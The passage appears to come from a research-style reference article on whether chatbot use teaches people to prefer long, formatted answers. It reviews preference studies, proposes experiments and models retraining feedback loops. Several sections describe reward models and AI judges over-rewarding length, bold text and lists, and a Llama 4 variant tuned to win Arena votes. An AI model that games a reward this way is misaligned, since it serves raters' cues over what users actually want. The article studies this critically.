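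People's taste in driving need not have changed, because caution makes more sense for a car that might crash. Similarly, a user who thinks a chatbot is knowledgeable might welcome a long answer, while one who thinks it makes things up might prefer a short answer with less to check. However, driving videos are very different from text, and watching one video is very different from using a chatbot for months.

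If users have learned to treat length as a sign of quality, their preferences should depend on how good the long answers were, as well as how many they read. Two people who had each read a thousand long answers, one from a reliable chatbot and the other from an unreliable one, should end up giving different weight to length.

### Users get better at reading the format

Stigler and Becker's account of music applies to headers and bullets. Suppose a newcomer takes 30 seconds to find the useful line in an answer, whether or not it is formatted. After a year of reading bulleted answers, the same person takes 28 seconds with a plain answer and 12 with a formatted one. They still want only to find the line quickly, but they now have a good reason to vote for bullets.

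Users who get faster at finding things in formatted answers could come to prefer them because they save time, without acquiring a taste for the formatting itself. If so, the preference should appear when people are looking for something and disappear when the layout saves no time, for example when they mean to read every word. The people whose reading speed improved most should also change their votes most. The preference should be mainly for structure, although skilled readers may mind length less if they can skip most of it.

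Stigler and Becker also expect older people to adapt less to a lasting change, because they have fewer years to benefit from new skills. That is more convincing for learning a trade than for learning to skim a list, which takes little effort at any age. A bigger problem is that chatbot users may not have had much left to learn about skimming. Most of Nielsen's test users were already scanning web pages in 1997, so people who had spent years online may have skimmed nearly as fast on their first day with ChatGPT as they do now.

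### The style wears out

People may get bored with long, heavily formatted answers as they see more of them. A rocket emoji next to a heading, for example, may seem cheerful at first but become irritating after hundreds of answers. If so, heavy users should come to like the style less, even if the answers stay just as good, and a few weeks away from it should restore some of its appeal.

Boredom counteracts the effect that Reber and colleagues described, in which repetition makes things easier to take in and therefore more pleasant. Both could affect the same person, who could come to like the style more over the first hundred answers and less over the next thousand. A study that compared only newcomers with very heavy users could miss the initial rise.

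Becoming less sensitive to a style could even make someone want more of it. Stigler and Becker give the example of heroin. Past use makes each dose less effective, so a user who badly wants the effect takes more. Similarly, a reader who relies on bold text to find the main point might want stronger emphasis once every bullet has a bold phrase. Most readers of sleep advice seem more likely to get irritated.

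The style could also lose its appeal because people associate it with machines. Freeburg describes a widespread belief online that em dashes, the long dashes that set off part of a sentence, give away AI writing. They are a poor clue, since GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words and the newer GPT-5.4 only 1.4, while eight published essays by people ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. But the belief can still put readers off the style, and people can pick it up from social media without using a chatbot much.

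The association with machines should matter most where readers expect a person to have written the text. Everyone who votes on Arena knows that a machine wrote both answers, so they learn nothing new about the author from an em dash or a row of emoji. In a condolence letter or a job application, the same features could seriously harm the reader's opinion of the sender. People could therefore dislike chatbot style in emails and still prefer it in chatbots.

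### What each route predicts

Several of these changes could happen at once and cancel out. If 40% of users became 10 points more likely to choose the longer answer, another 40% became 10 points less likely, and the rest stayed the same, the average would not change. Researchers need to look for the patterns below as well as a rise or fall in the average.

| Route | Direction of change | Does it reverse? | Does it carry over to human-written text? |
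|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted sense of normal | Towards whatever the user usually reads, longer or shorter | Yes, when the usual style changes, unless the liking has become permanent | Probably, to similar writing such as forum answers |
| Cue learning | Towards length if longer answers were better, away from it if they were worse | Yes, but slowly if users don't find out which answers were right | Not much, because the cue is about chatbots |
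| Reading skill | Towards headers and lists, with little effect on length | Slowly, as the skill fades | Yes, wherever the layout saves time |
| Wearing out through boredom | Away from the style | Yes, at least partly, after a break | Yes, if the text has the same style |
| Wearing out through association with machines | Away from the style | Only when people stop associating it with machines | Yes, and it should be strongest there |

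## Whether preferences have changed with use

If using chatbots gives people a taste for long, heavily formatted answers, the same person should judge such answers differently after a few years. Few studies follow the same people for that long. *PRISM-X* comes closest. In September 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated chatbot answers for the PRISM dataset in late 2023.

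### The same people two years apart

By 2025, the share of this group using chatbots daily had risen sixfold, to 32%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%. About three-quarters had increased their use, and 4% had reduced it. If ordinary use changes what people want from an answer, this group's preferences had plenty of opportunity to change.

Participants' stated preferences barely changed. In 2023 each participant wrote a few sentences telling an imaginary AI model how to behave. In 2025 the researchers showed people their old text, and 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Just under half edited the text when given the chance, changing about 120 characters on average, roughly a sentence.

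The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to identify the topics in both sets of statements, and sorted those topics into 20 themes. Only one theme, a wish for guidance tailored to the user, became clearly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. There was no detectable increase in the themes covering concise, simple wording or detailed explanations, and no theme concerned headers, lists or emoji. The researchers also placed the statements on a scale from short, direct answers to expansive ones. They chart the two years side by side but report no test of whether the balance shifted.

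The 92% figure is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it appears. People easily agree with something they wrote themselves, and the 53% who left their text alone count as unchanged even if they just wanted to finish the survey. Asking them to write a new answer from scratch would have been a harder test. The question also asked about principles and personality traits, which gave people little reason to mention formatting.

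Chen and colleagues found that participants' stated priorities in 2023 did not predict how much length affected their ratings. Someone could therefore have asked for honesty and accuracy in both years while the effect of length on their ratings doubled in between.

### What they chose in 2025

*PRISM-X* also recorded choices. Each participant held four conversations: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each, they typed an opening message, saw four answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models and rated them.

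All four were versions of Llama, Meta's open model. One was the standard version, and another received a description of the participant along with the question. The researchers had trained the other two on the 2023 ratings, one on everybody's ratings pooled and the other with an adjustment for each participant's own ratings.

In the opening choice, each extra 100 characters, or about 17 words, multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. If four answers were alike except that one was 100 characters longer, users would choose the longer one about 34% of the time instead of 25%.

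| Model | Average length of first answer (characters) | Share of opening choices won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, adjusted to the individual | about 355 | 31.8% |
| Trained on everybody's ratings | about 355 | 28.5% |
| Standard version | 306 | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the participant | 262 | 17.7% |

Training on the participants' ratings made the models write about 16% more, and the models that wrote longer answers were more popular. When the researchers controlled for length, the differences between the models shrank. The individually adjusted model kept a clear lead over the standard version, while the model trained on pooled ratings lost more of its advantage.

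The models learned to write longer answers from ratings collected in 2023, and people from the same group still preferred their answers in 2025. If two years of heavier use had turned most of these people against longer answers, the models should have done worse. But the results are equally consistent with the weight people gave to length staying the same or doubling.

With length held equal, participants also tended to give higher ratings to models whose answers were more concrete and tailored. GPT-5.4 scored each model's side of the conversation on this quality from 1 to 10, and each additional point was associated with a participant rating 4.9 points higher out of 100. An additional point for flattery was associated with a rating 2.3 points higher, and an additional point for acting like a friend with a rating 1.1 points higher.

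The published length weights for 2023 and 2025 can't be compared directly. Chen and colleagues measured the 2023 weight in rating points per standard deviation of length, whereas the 2025 weight is a change in odds per 100 characters. The answers also came from 21 models in 2023 and from a single family of models in 2025. If the 2023 models that wrote longer answers happened to be the better ones, length would have been a more useful sign of quality in 2023 than in 2025, and the length weight could have changed for that reason alone.

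The answers in both studies were also very short. In 2023 the researchers told the models to stay under 50 words, and the 2025 openings averaged roughly 45 to 60 words. A participant could have acquired a strong taste for 300-word answers with headers and emoji without it showing up in either study.

### What the linked data could show

The researchers have released the 2025 data with links to each person's 2023 records, so a better comparison is possible. To put the two years on the same footing, an analyst could count the highest-rated opening answer in each 2023 conversation as that person's choice. Both years would then consist of choices among up to four answers, and one regression could cover them all:

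$$P(i \text{ picks } j \text{ in year } t) = \frac{e^{\,w_{it} z_j + q_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,w_{it} z_k + q_k}}, \qquad w_{it} = a_i + b\,T_t + c\,U_{it}$$

Here *z* is an answer's length in hundreds of characters, and *q* is the general quality of the model that wrote it. The sum runs over all the answers on the screen. Person *i*'s length weight, *w*, has three parts. The first, *a*, is specific to the person and stays the same in both years. *T* is 0 in 2023 and 1 in 2025, so *b* captures any change that affected everyone, including the switch to different models. *U* is how often the person used chatbots that year, and *c*, the number of interest, measures how much people's length weights rose as their own use did.

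Suppose that between 2023 and 2025 the average length weight rose from 0.30 to 0.35 among people whose chatbot use stayed the same, and from 0.30 to 0.50 among people who went from no use to daily use. Something other than increased use must explain the rise of 0.05 in the first group. If it affected both groups equally, the remaining 0.15 of the rise in the second group was associated with their increased use.

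The data may be too thin to detect such a difference. Only about 106 of the 530 people reported no change in how often they used chatbots, and each person made just four opening choices in 2025. If answers to the same question typically differed by about 100 characters, a rough calculation suggests that a comparison of steady and increased users could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. The entire length effect in 2025 was about twice that, at 0.45 on the same scale (the logarithm of 1.57).

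Frequency of use is also a crude measure of exposure to long, formatted answers. A person who used ChatGPT daily in both years counts as unchanged, even though they read its answers for two more years. Another person may have gone from no use to daily use of a chatbot that answers in two plain sentences.

Even a clear result would leave the cause uncertain, because people chose how much to use chatbots. Those who were coming to like detailed answers anyway may have chosen to use chatbots more. A new job could also have increased both a person's chatbot use and their need for detail.

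### Newcomers and heavy users

It is quicker to compare inexperienced and experienced users at one time. Among Chen and colleagues' participants, about 10% described themselves as not familiar with language models, 61% as somewhat familiar and 28% as very familiar. Their data could be used to test whether the weight people give to length differs with experience. The researchers instead planned to test whether experienced people's ratings matched their stated priorities more closely. That would not show whether the length weight differs, because people could get better at recognising what they want without caring any more or less about length.

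Heavy users may have been different from the start, which is a problem for any test of whether use changes preferences. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied 11,905 people who appeared to have started using Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They compared each person's early use of the chatbot with their later use, and people who used it on only a few days with people who used it on many.

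Heavy users wrote longer sentences, had longer conversations and gave the chatbot more professional and creative work than light users did, and these differences were already present in their first conversations. Individuals changed little over the six months. The complexity of their messages, measured by sentence length, rose by 6% to 10%, and the share of conversations in which they got their task done rose by at most 2%. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as these changes.

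If heavy users turned out to have a higher length weight than newcomers, the same explanation could apply. People who want long, detailed answers get more out of a long-winded chatbot and keep using it, while people who find it tiresome leave. After a year, the remaining users would like length more than the average newcomer does, even if nobody's taste had changed.

Hicke and Tomlinson give some reason to doubt that chatbot use quickly changes people, as does the study by Zhu and colleagues of how people phrase their requests. But both studies looked at what people wrote and asked for, and someone may type the same sort of question for years while coming to expect much longer replies. Hicke and Tomlinson also acknowledge that averages can hide changes in opposite directions.

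### Votes in different years

Arena has collected votes since 2023, but published estimates of the weight voters give to length show no clear trend that might suggest a learned taste. The length coefficient was about 0.24 in both August 2024 and April 2025. The October 2026 estimates by Huang and colleagues came from different voters and are too uncertain to show a rise or a fall.

The voters, questions and answers all changed a great deal, so a flat trend is not strong evidence that preferences stayed the same. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed about 242,000 Arena comparisons from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025. In less than a year, the average answer became 77% longer and contained much more formatting.

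| Average per answer | June to August 2024 | April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 563 | 995 |
| Headers | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Pieces of bold text | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Bulleted items | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Share of answers with a table | 2% | 10% |
| Share of answers with emoji | 2% | 15% |

Longer answers could lower the length coefficient even if tastes stayed the same. In the French votes, extra length helped an answer much less once answers were already long. If the same holds on Arena, adding 200 tokens should have won fewer votes in 2025 than in 2024, because most answers already covered the essentials. A coefficient that stayed near 0.24 could then mean that voters had come to like length enough to offset the diminishing returns. It could equally mean that tastes did not change and returns did not diminish.

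The length coefficient measures the effect of one standard deviation of extra length, so it also depends on how much answers vary in length. If models come to differ more in how much they write, a standard deviation represents more words, and the coefficient rises even though voters care just as much about each word as before.

The mix of questions changed too. Between the two periods, requests for practical guidance rose from 10% to 19% of English comparisons, and maths questions fell from 11% to 4%. Caoui found that length helped most in writing, casual conversation, practical guidance and requests for information. Together these made up 71% of comparisons in 2024 and 78% in 2025. This shift alone would have raised the average length weight slightly, even if nobody's taste had changed. Similarly, over six months in 2024, simple factual look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of what Bing Copilot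 users asked for, while requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%.

New voters can have a bigger effect. Suppose programmers choose the longer answer 52% of the time and students 62% of the time, and neither group's preferences change. If programmers cast 80% of the votes and students the rest, the longer answer wins 54% of the time. If more students join and the programmers' share falls to 30%, it wins 59% of the time. On a chart of the votes, this rise would look just like a growing taste for length.

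Hicke and Tomlinson found that behaviour across Bing Copilot's whole user base shifted about three times as much as behaviour within individuals. Most of the shift came from new users whose habits differed from those of earlier users. Researchers outside Arena cannot rule out the same explanation using its public data, because the 2025 release identifies users only within a single session and so cannot be used to follow a voter from one month to the next.

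Caoui does not estimate style effects separately for each year. He pools both periods to estimate how much users value different qualities of an answer, and assumes those values stay the same. Caoui also states that the results hold if voters' standards for an acceptable answer shift over time, but the appendix meant to show this is blank in the December 2025 draft. In any case, higher standards would not necessarily mean a stronger preference for length.

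Fitting the model separately to votes from 2024 and 2025 would be easy, but the answer might depend heavily on how the model is specified. Caoui estimated an average length coefficient of 0.086 when assuming that all users had the same tastes, and 0.694 from the same votes when letting tastes vary between users and questions. A difference between two studies from different years could therefore come from their statistical methods rather than a change in voters' tastes.

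A voting site could remove much of this uncertainty by saving a few hundred pairs of answers and showing them to voters every year. Because the questions and answers would stay the same, any change in the length weight would have to come from the voters. The site could invite some of the same people back to see whether existing voters had changed their minds or new voters had different preferences. The old answers might begin to look dated, but that would also be informative if it happened because voters had started to find plain answers bare.

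### Signs that people are tired of the style

Some evidence suggests that people want less of the style. Caoui notes that OpenAI lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. In Freeburg's test essays, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic used little or no markdown, while some earlier ones used a lot.

The setting lets users choose more emoji or fewer, so it shows that they disagree but not which way opinion is moving. The share of users who chose each option would be better evidence, though it would understate any discontent because many people never open the settings. A new model that writes more plainly could reflect complaints, the company's own taste, or an unrelated change in training.

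At least one episode, though, suggests that users may come to like the style they are used to. After OpenAI released GPT-5, it brought back the older GPT-4o because, according to Caoui, users still preferred its style even though GPT-5 was more capable. But they may have liked GPT-4o's style from the first day. Style also includes tone, so the users who wanted GPT-4o back may have missed its warmth and not cared about its formatting.

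Requests for brevity are another possible sign. In the 2023 PRISM conversations, far more people asked for longer answers than for shorter ones. Chen and colleagues also found that 32% of participants praised an answer for its detail and 12% praised one for being brief, while 12% mentioned formatting. But those answers were so short that the comments are weak evidence of whether people find today's answers too long. Counting the same kinds of comments on current answers would provide better evidence, though it still could not show whether people's preferences had changed.

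People who complain online may not be typical either. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 60% like bullet points, 30% do not care and 10% dislike them. If one in a hundred of those who dislike them complains online, there will be 10,000 complaints, while hardly anybody will post to say that the bullet points were fine. The number of complaints depends on how common the opinion is, but also on how strongly the unhappy users feel, how many users there are and how easy it is to complain.

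Votes are a better indication of how many people share the complaint, because satisfied users vote too. Caoui estimates the average effect of each style feature and how much that effect varies between users. The average effect of emoji was slightly positive, at 0.093, but the standard deviation between users was 1.176. If tastes follow a bell curve, as the model assumes, emoji would make about 47% of users less likely to vote for an answer. For length, the average was 0.694 and the standard deviation was 1.098, so the figure is about 26%.

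These shares are rough. Arena users cast only about two votes each in the 2024 data, which is little evidence for estimating how people differ, and Caoui suspects that the site attracts engineers, researchers and other enthusiasts. Still, the shares suggest that many users dislike emoji and that a sizeable minority dislike long answers. They are also consistent with emoji having a small average effect because strong likes and dislikes offset each other.

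None of this shows that people have grown tired of the style, since someone who dislikes emoji in 2026 may have disliked them in 2022. To show either weariness or a growing taste, researchers would need earlier and later judgements from the same people.

### An experiment that would decide it

Researchers could run the thought experiment about the terse and the effusive chatbot as a real study. They could recruit people who use a chatbot most days and randomly assign them to three groups for six months. One group would use a terse chatbot, one would use an effusive chatbot, and one would keep using their usual chatbots for comparison.

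The terse and effusive chatbots should run on the same underlying model and give the same facts. Otherwise, people might come to prefer one style because it came with better answers, rather than because they acquired a taste for it. The model could write a short answer first and then, for the effusive group, expand it without adding information.

Everyone would judge the same pairs of answers before and after the six months, knowing that both answers in a pair had the same content. Each answer would come in four forms: short and plain, short and formatted, long and plain, and long and formatted. Comparing these would separate a taste for length from a taste for formatting, and a few extra pairs could test emoji. The learned taste would be the effusive group's average change in preference minus the terse group's.

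The study would need to be fairly large because people are inconsistent. In *PRISM-X*, participants rated and ranked the four models after talking to them, and they ranked their highest-rated model first only 69% of the time. If each person judged 40 pairs on each occasion, and people's real changes varied by about 10 percentage points, it would take about 400 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 3 points, or about 140 per group for a difference of 5 points.

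Dropouts could bias the result. If people who hate emoji abandon the effusive chatbot in the first week, those who remain will like the style more than the original group did, and the researchers might mistake this for a change in taste. They should ask everyone to judge the pairs again, including people who stopped using the chatbot. This will be hard because only 35% of the original PRISM participants came back after two years, although a six-month study should lose fewer.

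Participants would also have to use the assigned chatbot for most of their chats. The researchers could ask how much participants used other chatbots and check how many answers each person read. They should record how often people asked the chatbot for shorter or more detailed answers, since a change in those requests would be a sign that preferences were changing in ordinary use.

A few additions would help to explain any change:

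- Some pairs would come without the assurance that the content was the same. A difference between the groups only on these pairs would suggest that people had learned a quality cue.
- Timed searches for a fact in plain and formatted answers, before and after, would help to show whether people had come to prefer headers for a practical reason.
- Some pairs would contain emails or articles written by people, to find out whether the preference carried over to other reading.
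- Everyone would use the same chatbot for a further two months and then judge the pairs again, which would show whether the change lasted.

Almost everyone in such a study would already have read many chatbot answers, since by 2025 only 2% of the *PRISM-X* participants had never used a chatbot. The effusive group might therefore change little because its members had acquired the taste years earlier. This makes the terse group especially important, because six months of short answers should weaken a taste for long ones if that taste came from chatbots and depends on continued exposure.

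If the two groups ended up within a point or two of each other, a strong taste that rises and falls with what people read would be very unlikely. People might still acquire a permanent taste in their first few weeks with a chatbot. To test that, researchers would need people who had never used one, perhaps older adults or people in places where chatbots have only recently become available.

Simulated participants would not be a good substitute for real ones, though they would be much cheaper. *PRISM-X* had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. GPT-4o picked the person's favourite model 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. There would also be little reason to trust a simulation of how six months of reading changes a person, because there are no records of real people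 going through this to check it against.

A large chatbot company could run a simpler version with far less effort. It could give a new, plainer model to a random half of its users a few months before everyone else, then ask both halves to choose between the same pairs of answers. The two halves would start out alike, so the company would not need to test them beforehand. It would also have enough users to detect a difference of less than one percentage point. However, a new model usually differs from the old one in accuracy as well as style, so the cleanest test would keep the same model and change only the instructions about length and formatting.

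## How a learned taste would build up through retraining

Companies train new chatbots on users' votes, so if chatbots teach people to like long answers, those people's votes could make the next chatbots wordier and strengthen the taste further. But answers can also get longer even if nobody's taste changes, because training can exaggerate a preference that people already have. Longer answers are therefore poor evidence of a learned taste. Caoui found that the average answer on Arena grew by 77% in less than a year, but exaggeration alone could have caused that growth.

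### How training exaggerates a taste that stays fixed

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, gave an early demonstration with small open models. One of their reward models learned from the WebGPT comparisons, in which raters had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet the model's scores correlated strongly with length, at an average of 0.72 among eight answers to the same question. Training on those scores raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230.

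Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain in score came from length by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing scores before and after training within each band. On the WebGPT questions, answers of the same length scored hardly any higher after training, and only 2% of the total gain came from anything other than length. That share was 27% for a set of ordinary conversations and 53% for technical questions, where the answers had been close to the length limit from the start.

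They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length, with the top score for a chosen length. On the WebGPT questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. Such judges may favour length themselves, but when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, those answers won only 48% of the time, although they were longer. Training towards length must have changed something else too, perhaps making the answers more descriptive.

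A slight preference can turn into a strong one because length is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues found that their reward models learned little from most pairs of answers. The models' confident predictions mostly followed length, even when they were wrong. A reward model can also apply a rule beyond the answers that people compared. Suppose users like 300-word answers best, but every answer they voted on had between 100 and 250 words. The votes would show only that longer is better, and a reward model that learned this rule would score a 500-word answer above a 300-word one.

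Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much data it takes to bias a reward model towards a format. They removed every answer with bold text or lists from a set of preference data, then added a few pairs of otherwise identical answers in which the preferred one had the format. When such pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model scored the version with a list higher in 77.5% of test pairs, up from 51%, and the version with bold text higher in 88%, up from 57.5%. For lists, 0.14% of the data was enough to reach 71.5%.

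Those added pairs gave an unusually clear signal, since the answers differed only in format and the formatted one was always preferred. Ordinary votes are much noisier, but ordinary data contain many more formatted answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model without removing any of them, it favoured bold text in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%.

The simplest way developers can then use the tilted reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes *n* answers to a question and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Suppose 30% of the chatbot's answers contain a list, and the reward model always scores answers with lists above those without. The best of four will contain a list unless all four lack one, so the share of users who see a list rises from 30% to 76% (1 − 0.7⁴) without any change to the chatbot itself.

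Real reward models respond to many other things, so the actual effect is smaller. Using a reward model biased towards lists and bold text, Zhang and colleagues found that as *n* increased, the share of answers containing a list rose from 57.1% to 64.4%, and the share with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%.

Repeated preference training changes the chatbot too. In each round, the chatbot writes several answers to each question, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and training makes answers like the best one more likely and answers like the worst one less likely. The updated chatbot then answers a new batch of questions in the next round. Zhang and colleagues compared three such rounds of 20,000 questions each with a single round of all 60,000, and with standard reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores new answers throughout training. All three methods started from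 the same model and used a reward model biased towards both formats.

| Training | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| One round | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 46.9% |

Repetition matters partly because each round starts from the answers that the last one encouraged. Training also penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model, which normally limits such changes. Zhang and colleagues, like other researchers, replaced the reference with the newest model after each round, so the penalty limited how far the model could move in one round but not how far it could move over many.

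Nobody voted during these rounds and the reward model stayed the same, so a change in taste cannot explain the increase. Some of the increase may have made the answers better. After three rounds, GPT-4, judging with a correction for length, preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's own 33% of the time, up from 10% before training, though GPT-4 also tends to favour bold text and lists.

Length grows in the same way. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original model's answers averaged 901 characters, or about 150 words. After one round of training on existing preference data and four more on new questions, with a fixed reward model as the judge, they averaged 1,709 characters. When the chatbot from the previous round judged the new answers instead, the average reached 2,412 characters, or about 400 words.

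In that last version, the judge changed along with the answers, roughly as users' tastes might. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two judges differed in other ways and the researchers also used different training settings.

Real voters could have stopped some of this growth. If users want 300 words and the chatbot has reached 500, new votes should favour shorter answers, and so should a reward model trained on them. A reward model that developers never update cannot correct for answers that have become too long. How much training exaggerates a fixed taste therefore depends on how often developers collect new votes and how well those votes reflect what people want once they have read the whole answer.

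### The Llama 4 variant that Meta tuned for votes

In April 2025 a model from Meta reached second place on Arena, then called LMArena, with a score of 1417. Meta called it an "experimental chat version" in its announcement. It was different from Llama 4 Maverick, the open model that Meta had just released, though the programmer Simon Willison at first confused the two in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made that clearer.

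LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the contests. In them, the variant consistently wrote longer and more formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also added the version Meta had released to the public, which Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* puts in 32nd place.

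Style and tone probably explain part of the thirty-place difference between the two models, since Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that the variant dropped in the ranking after they adjusted for both. The variant may also have been warmer or more helpful, but Meta has not said exactly how it was tuned.

Meta may also have benefited from something like best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site leading up to the release. Companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. If the variants differed in style, picking the winner would also pick the style that voters liked most, even if Meta didn't intend to.

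In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues showed how much a company can gain from the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a set of Arena-style questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Practice on similar questions could explain much of the gain, so it doesn't measure the effect of style alone. But it shows that training can quickly adapt a model to one group of voters.

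The Llama 4 episode can be explained without a learned taste. The voters' preferences could have stayed the same while Meta found a better way to satisfy them.

### What happens if the taste moves too

A simple model, made up for this reference with assumed numbers, shows what a learned taste would add. Let *L* be the average length of a chatbot's answers and *T* the length that users want, both in words. Each round, the company retrains the chatbot on new votes, and users read the results:

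$$L_{t+1} = L_t + a\,(T_t + b - L_t), \qquad T_{t+1} = T_t + c\,(L_t - T_t)$$

In the first equation, each round of training moves answers a fraction *a* of the way towards a target, which is the length users currently want plus an overshoot, *b*. In the second, users' taste moves a fraction *c* of the way towards what they have been reading. This is the earlier equation for a user's sense of normal length, with *c* in place of *a* and a round of training in place of a week. This example assumes that *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2.

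Suppose first that training aims exactly at what users want, so *b* is zero. A chatbot starts out too wordy, with 400-word answers for users who want 300. In the first round the answers shrink by 50 words and the users' taste rises by 20. They go on approaching each other until they meet. To find where, note that for every *a* words that *L* moves, *T* moves *c* words the other way, so *cL* + *aT* never changes. At the meeting point the two lengths are equal, which gives

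$$L = T = \frac{cL_0 + aT_0}{a + c} = \frac{0.2 \times 400 + 0.5 \times 300}{0.7} \approx 329$$

Users have acquired a taste for answers that are 29 words longer, and the process ends there. A learned taste does not keep growing just because companies train on it. If training gives people answers of exactly the length they want, they don't get used to longer ones.

Now suppose that training overshoots by 60 words, and that answers and taste both start at 300. The answers pull ahead, the taste follows, and the target moves up with it. The gap between them settles where both rise at the same speed. Calling the gap *g*, answers rise by *a*(*b* − *g*) each round and the taste by *cg*. These are equal when *g* = *ab*/(*a* + *c*), or about 43 words, and each round then adds

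$$\frac{acb}{a + c} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2 \times 60}{0.7} \approx 8.6 \text{ words}$$

to both. In this version the growth never stops, which is hardly realistic. People also read emails, books and news articles, and these should pull their taste back towards the one they had before chatbots. A third term adds this pull:

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + c\,(L_t - T_t) + k\,(T_0 - T_t)$$

Growth now stops when the pull of the old taste is as strong as the pull of the longer answers. By then the answers are *b* words longer than users want, so *cb* = *k*(*T* − *T*₀), and therefore

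$$T = T_0 + \frac{cb}{k}$$

If users originally want 300 words and *k* is 0.1, they end up wanting 420 words and getting 480. If their taste had never changed, they would have wanted 300 and got 360.

| | Taste fixed: wanted / written | Taste moves freely | Taste moves, with a pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 rounds | 300 / 358 | 331 / 373 | 327 / 372 |
| After 10 rounds | 300 / 360 | 373 / 416 | 355 / 404 |
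| After 20 rounds | 300 / 360 | 459 / 502 | 388 / 443 |
| In the end | 300 / 360 | No limit | 420 / 480 |

Compounding therefore needs both an overshoot and a taste that moves. Answers stop at 360 words if taste stays fixed, and without an overshoot the pull eventually returns both answers and taste to 300. When both are present, the moving taste triples the overshoot's effect on the answers, from 60 extra words to 180, because the final excess is *b*(1 + *c*/*k*) and *c* is twice *k*.

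Prior taste limits how long answers become, but a weaker pull back toward that taste raises the limit. If people read little besides chatbot answers and *k* falls to 0.05, they end up wanting 540 words and getting 600. Someone who grows up with chatbots may have almost no prior taste to return to.

The taste also grows slowly. After ten rounds of retraining, which would take a decade at one round a year, it is less than halfway to its ceiling. After five rounds, answers are only about 14 words longer than they would be with a fixed taste, so it would be hard to tell a learned taste from a fixed one by tracking answer length alone. But repeated tests of what users want would show a rise of 27 words if the taste were learned and no rise if it were fixed.

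The ceiling also depends on the assumption that the overshoot stays at 60 words however long answers get. If the overshoot is instead a fixed 20% of the length users want, it starts at the same 60 words but grows as they come to want longer answers, and they end up wanting 500 words and getting 600. At 50% or more, there is no ceiling, because the push from longer answers grows at least as fast as the pull back, though no chatbot is likely to keep that up for long.

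### Which of these quantities anyone has measured

Laboratory studies give some idea of *a*, the speed at which training changes answers. A few rounds of training nearly doubled answer length in Kim and colleagues' experiment, while tuning on participants' ratings in *PRISM-X* increased it by about 16%. Neither figure applies directly to a commercial chatbot, because companies combine votes with other signals and do not publish their weights.

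There is good evidence that overshoot exists, but not of how many words it amounts to. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, reward models tended to favour the padded answers that people rejected. A chatbot trained on those reward models would tend to write more than its readers want, unless something else held it back. OpenAI also blamed ChatGPT's early wordiness partly on training that had optimised too hard for raters' preferences. To measure *b* for a finished chatbot, a company could show users the same answer at several lengths, find the length they like best, and subtract it from the length the chatbot normally writes. The result would differ between recipes and legal questions.

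The two quantities that matter most for a learned taste, *c* and *k*, are unknown. The linked *PRISM-X* data might eventually give a rough idea of *c*, at least for short answers. Estimating *k* would require measuring how quickly the taste faded in people who had acquired it and then read fewer chatbot answers. The original taste, *T*₀, is not much better known. Askers on Yahoo Answers favoured longer replies in 2008, but nobody recorded the length beyond which they would have stopped preferring them.

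The 420 and 480 words depend on assuming that *c* is 0.2, so they are not a forecast. If *c* is 0.02, users end up wanting only 12 more words than they did at first, which nobody would notice. If *c* is zero, there is no learned taste to build up.

### AI judges that favour the style

Developers often use AI models to judge answers, and those judgements can add to the overshoot. Suppose half the judgements come from users who want 300 words and half from an AI judge whose scores peak at 420, and developers train the chatbot to aim for the midpoint, 360 words. The AI judge then accounts for the entire 60-word overshoot. This overshoot shrinks as users' preferred length approaches 420 words, so with the same *c* and *k* as before, that length stops growing at 360 words, when users get 390.

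Evidence that AI judges favour length is mixed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers in which another model had expanded one answer to almost three times its length. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini 2.5 models preferred the expanded answers, and the share of pairs in which they chose the longer answer was 24 to 44 percentage points higher than the share in which they chose the shorter one. GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter answer. When the short version was an answer cut off partway through, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time, so none of them simply disliked length.

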